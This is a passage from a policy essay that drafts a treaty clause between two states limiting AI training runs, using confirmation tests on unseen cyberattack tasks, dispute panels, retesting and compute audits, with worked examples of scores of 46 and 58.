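If training continues during a dispute, A gains by disputing everything, but if A alone must stop, B gains by making accusations. The first problem has arisen at the WTO, where some countries that had lost a case prevented a final ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body after the United States had blocked new appointments to it and it could no longer hear them. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes these as appeals "into the void".

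The A–B treaty could instead freeze the size of both parties' training runs until there is a ruling. A couldn't use the delay to build a bigger model, and B would face the same restriction if it made a false accusation. But a state that was ahead and only wanted to keep its lead might welcome a freeze, and could bring weak challenges to get one. Limiting each party to one challenge per model would reduce this problem without removing it.

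A deadline for the ruling limits the losses from the freeze. But rushed judges are more likely to make mistakes, and Beshkar's model shows how much depends on accuracy. The treaty also has to say which finding stands if the judges miss the deadline, or the deadline will be useless. The parties should appoint the judges and their substitutes before any dispute, so that neither can stop the process by leaving a seat empty.

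### The A–B clause, redrafted

A clause built from these pieces might read as follows. The numbers are illustrations, and A and B would have to negotiate them.

1. Each party declares every model that its laboratories train with more than a tenth of the permitted compute, and seals a copy. An outside auditor checks its compute accounts. If a party fails to declare a model, the panel presumes that the model is over the threshold.
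2. An independent custodian gives each declared model 100 unseen cyberattack tasks, using at least the agreed minimum of tools, attempts and spending. A task doesn't count as solved if the model obtained the answer from outside the test.
3. A score of 41 or more opens a review within 30 days. In the same period the custodian runs a confirmation test of 400 further unseen tasks.
4. If the model solves at least 201 of the 400, its owner restricts access to it until the panel approves the safeguards. For 90 days, neither party trains a model larger than its largest completed one. The owner may rebut the finding with evidence that the panel can examine.
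5. If the model solves at least 220 of the 400, and the review has lasted 90 days without agreement, the party that did not build it may double its own training limit for six months. Its limit is then half the normal one for the next six months, during which it can't use this right again. Inspections and reports continue throughout.
6. Each party may challenge one finding per model before a panel that both appoint, with substitutes, when the treaty takes effect. The panel rules within 45 days. Until then, neither party trains a model larger than its largest completed one. If the panel misses the deadline, the custodian's finding stands.
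7. When the custodian can reproduce a new technique that raises scores, it retests older models within 30 days. The owner's duties begin when it receives the result.
8. A party may withdraw from the treaty on twelve months' notice, and the limits bind it until the notice expires.

The confirmation test makes the graded standards more practical. With 400 independent tasks, a model must pass 220 (55%) for the whole 95% interval to lie above 50%, compared with 60% on a 100-task test. A model with a true success rate of 45% has only about a 2% chance of passing more than half of the 400 tasks (201 or more).

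The waiting period in point 5 has a precedent in trade law. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, analyse a rule that bars a country from using an escape clause again for as long as its last use lasted. This restriction is easy to observe and requires no transfer of money. A and B could also let the panel set the waiting period in each case. Beshkar (2016), in *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements*, finds that an agreement can work well when a party that departs from it owes only the damages an arbitrator specifies.

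Nobody can be sure that half a year at half the limit is the right condition. If it is too lenient, B will use the right whenever a review fails, and may make sure that reviews fail. If it is too strict, B will give notice and leave. The cap on doubling matters at least as much, because it restricts the damage a wrong guess can do.

### A score of 46

A's model solves 46 of the 100 tasks. This score would not have triggered the original clause, because 46 is below 50, and B could only have complained. Under the new clause, the score opens a review and starts the confirmation test.

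If the model's true success rate is 46%, it will solve about 184 of the 400 tasks, and it has about a 5% chance of reaching the 201 that would trigger a pause. With 184 solved, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 51%, so the test doesn't quite rule out that the model is over the threshold. If B objects, it can bring its one challenge, which freezes the size of training runs for up to 45 days, but it will probably lose unless it can show that the custodian made too little effort.

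The whole process takes at most about 75 days. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it will grow by about 40% in that time. The process is still slow, but it is much faster than the fifteen months it would take to reach conciliation under the Vienna Convention.

### A score of 58, challenged for contamination

A's next model scores 58, and A says leaked tasks inflated the result. Under the original clause, the parties would have had to settle how many points the leak added before they knew whether the treaty applied.

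Under the new clause, the parties don't have to settle whether the leak inflated the 58% score. That score only opens a review, and the pause depends on how the model does on 400 tasks it should never have seen. If A is right and the leak added ten points, the model's true rate is 48% and it has about a 20% chance of triggering a pause. If there was no leak, the chance is over 99%. The fresh tasks would also expose a model that A had trained to fail the leaked tasks.

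This works only while the custodian's tasks stay secret. If A can show that they leaked from the custodian, the confirmation test is no more reliable than the first test, and the panel has to decide from the logs.

### A new technique for an old model

Suppose one of A's models scored 30 a year ago, and a university publishes software that raises its score to 65. That is a smaller rise than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

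The custodian reproduces the technique and retests the model. The model again scores well above 41, and the confirmation test follows. If the model solves 260 of the 400 tasks, A must restrict access and both parties must pause. Under point 7, A was not in breach before it received that result. The custodian would also retest B's older models, some of which may well have crossed the threshold.

Restricting access won't work if A has already published the model's weights. Alaga and Schuett conclude that developers in their scheme should not release frontier models openly. A and B could adopt that rule for new models.

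The escape in point 5 doesn't fit this case well either. B gets a right to train bigger models because of an unrelated university's discovery, and if B's models have crossed the line too, A gets the same right. A treaty meant to slow training would then let both sides speed up. The parties might therefore exclude retested models from point 5 and leave them to the review.

### Models that a party never declares

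All three disputes begin with a model that A has handed over. The clause is much less effective when A keeps a model secret and uses it only inside its own laboratories, perhaps to design the next one. Point 1 presumes that such a model is over the threshold, but B has to discover the model first.

Compute accounts are the best available check, but they have gaps. Dean and Larsen expect the basic version of their scheme to fail against a determined cheat. They think extra measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. The attacks that worry them most include using computers outside the company and labelling capability research as something else.

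If A has a million chips, a 6% error amounts to 60,000 chips. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, they could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than five hours. The error matters less only if the total number of chips is small or the permitted runs are very large.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could find some of what is missing from the accounts, but B might not be able to use a secret source before the panel. A would then face the same calculation as when it decides how hard to test its models. With the same costs, A gains by hiding the model whenever B's chance of proving it exists is below one in three.
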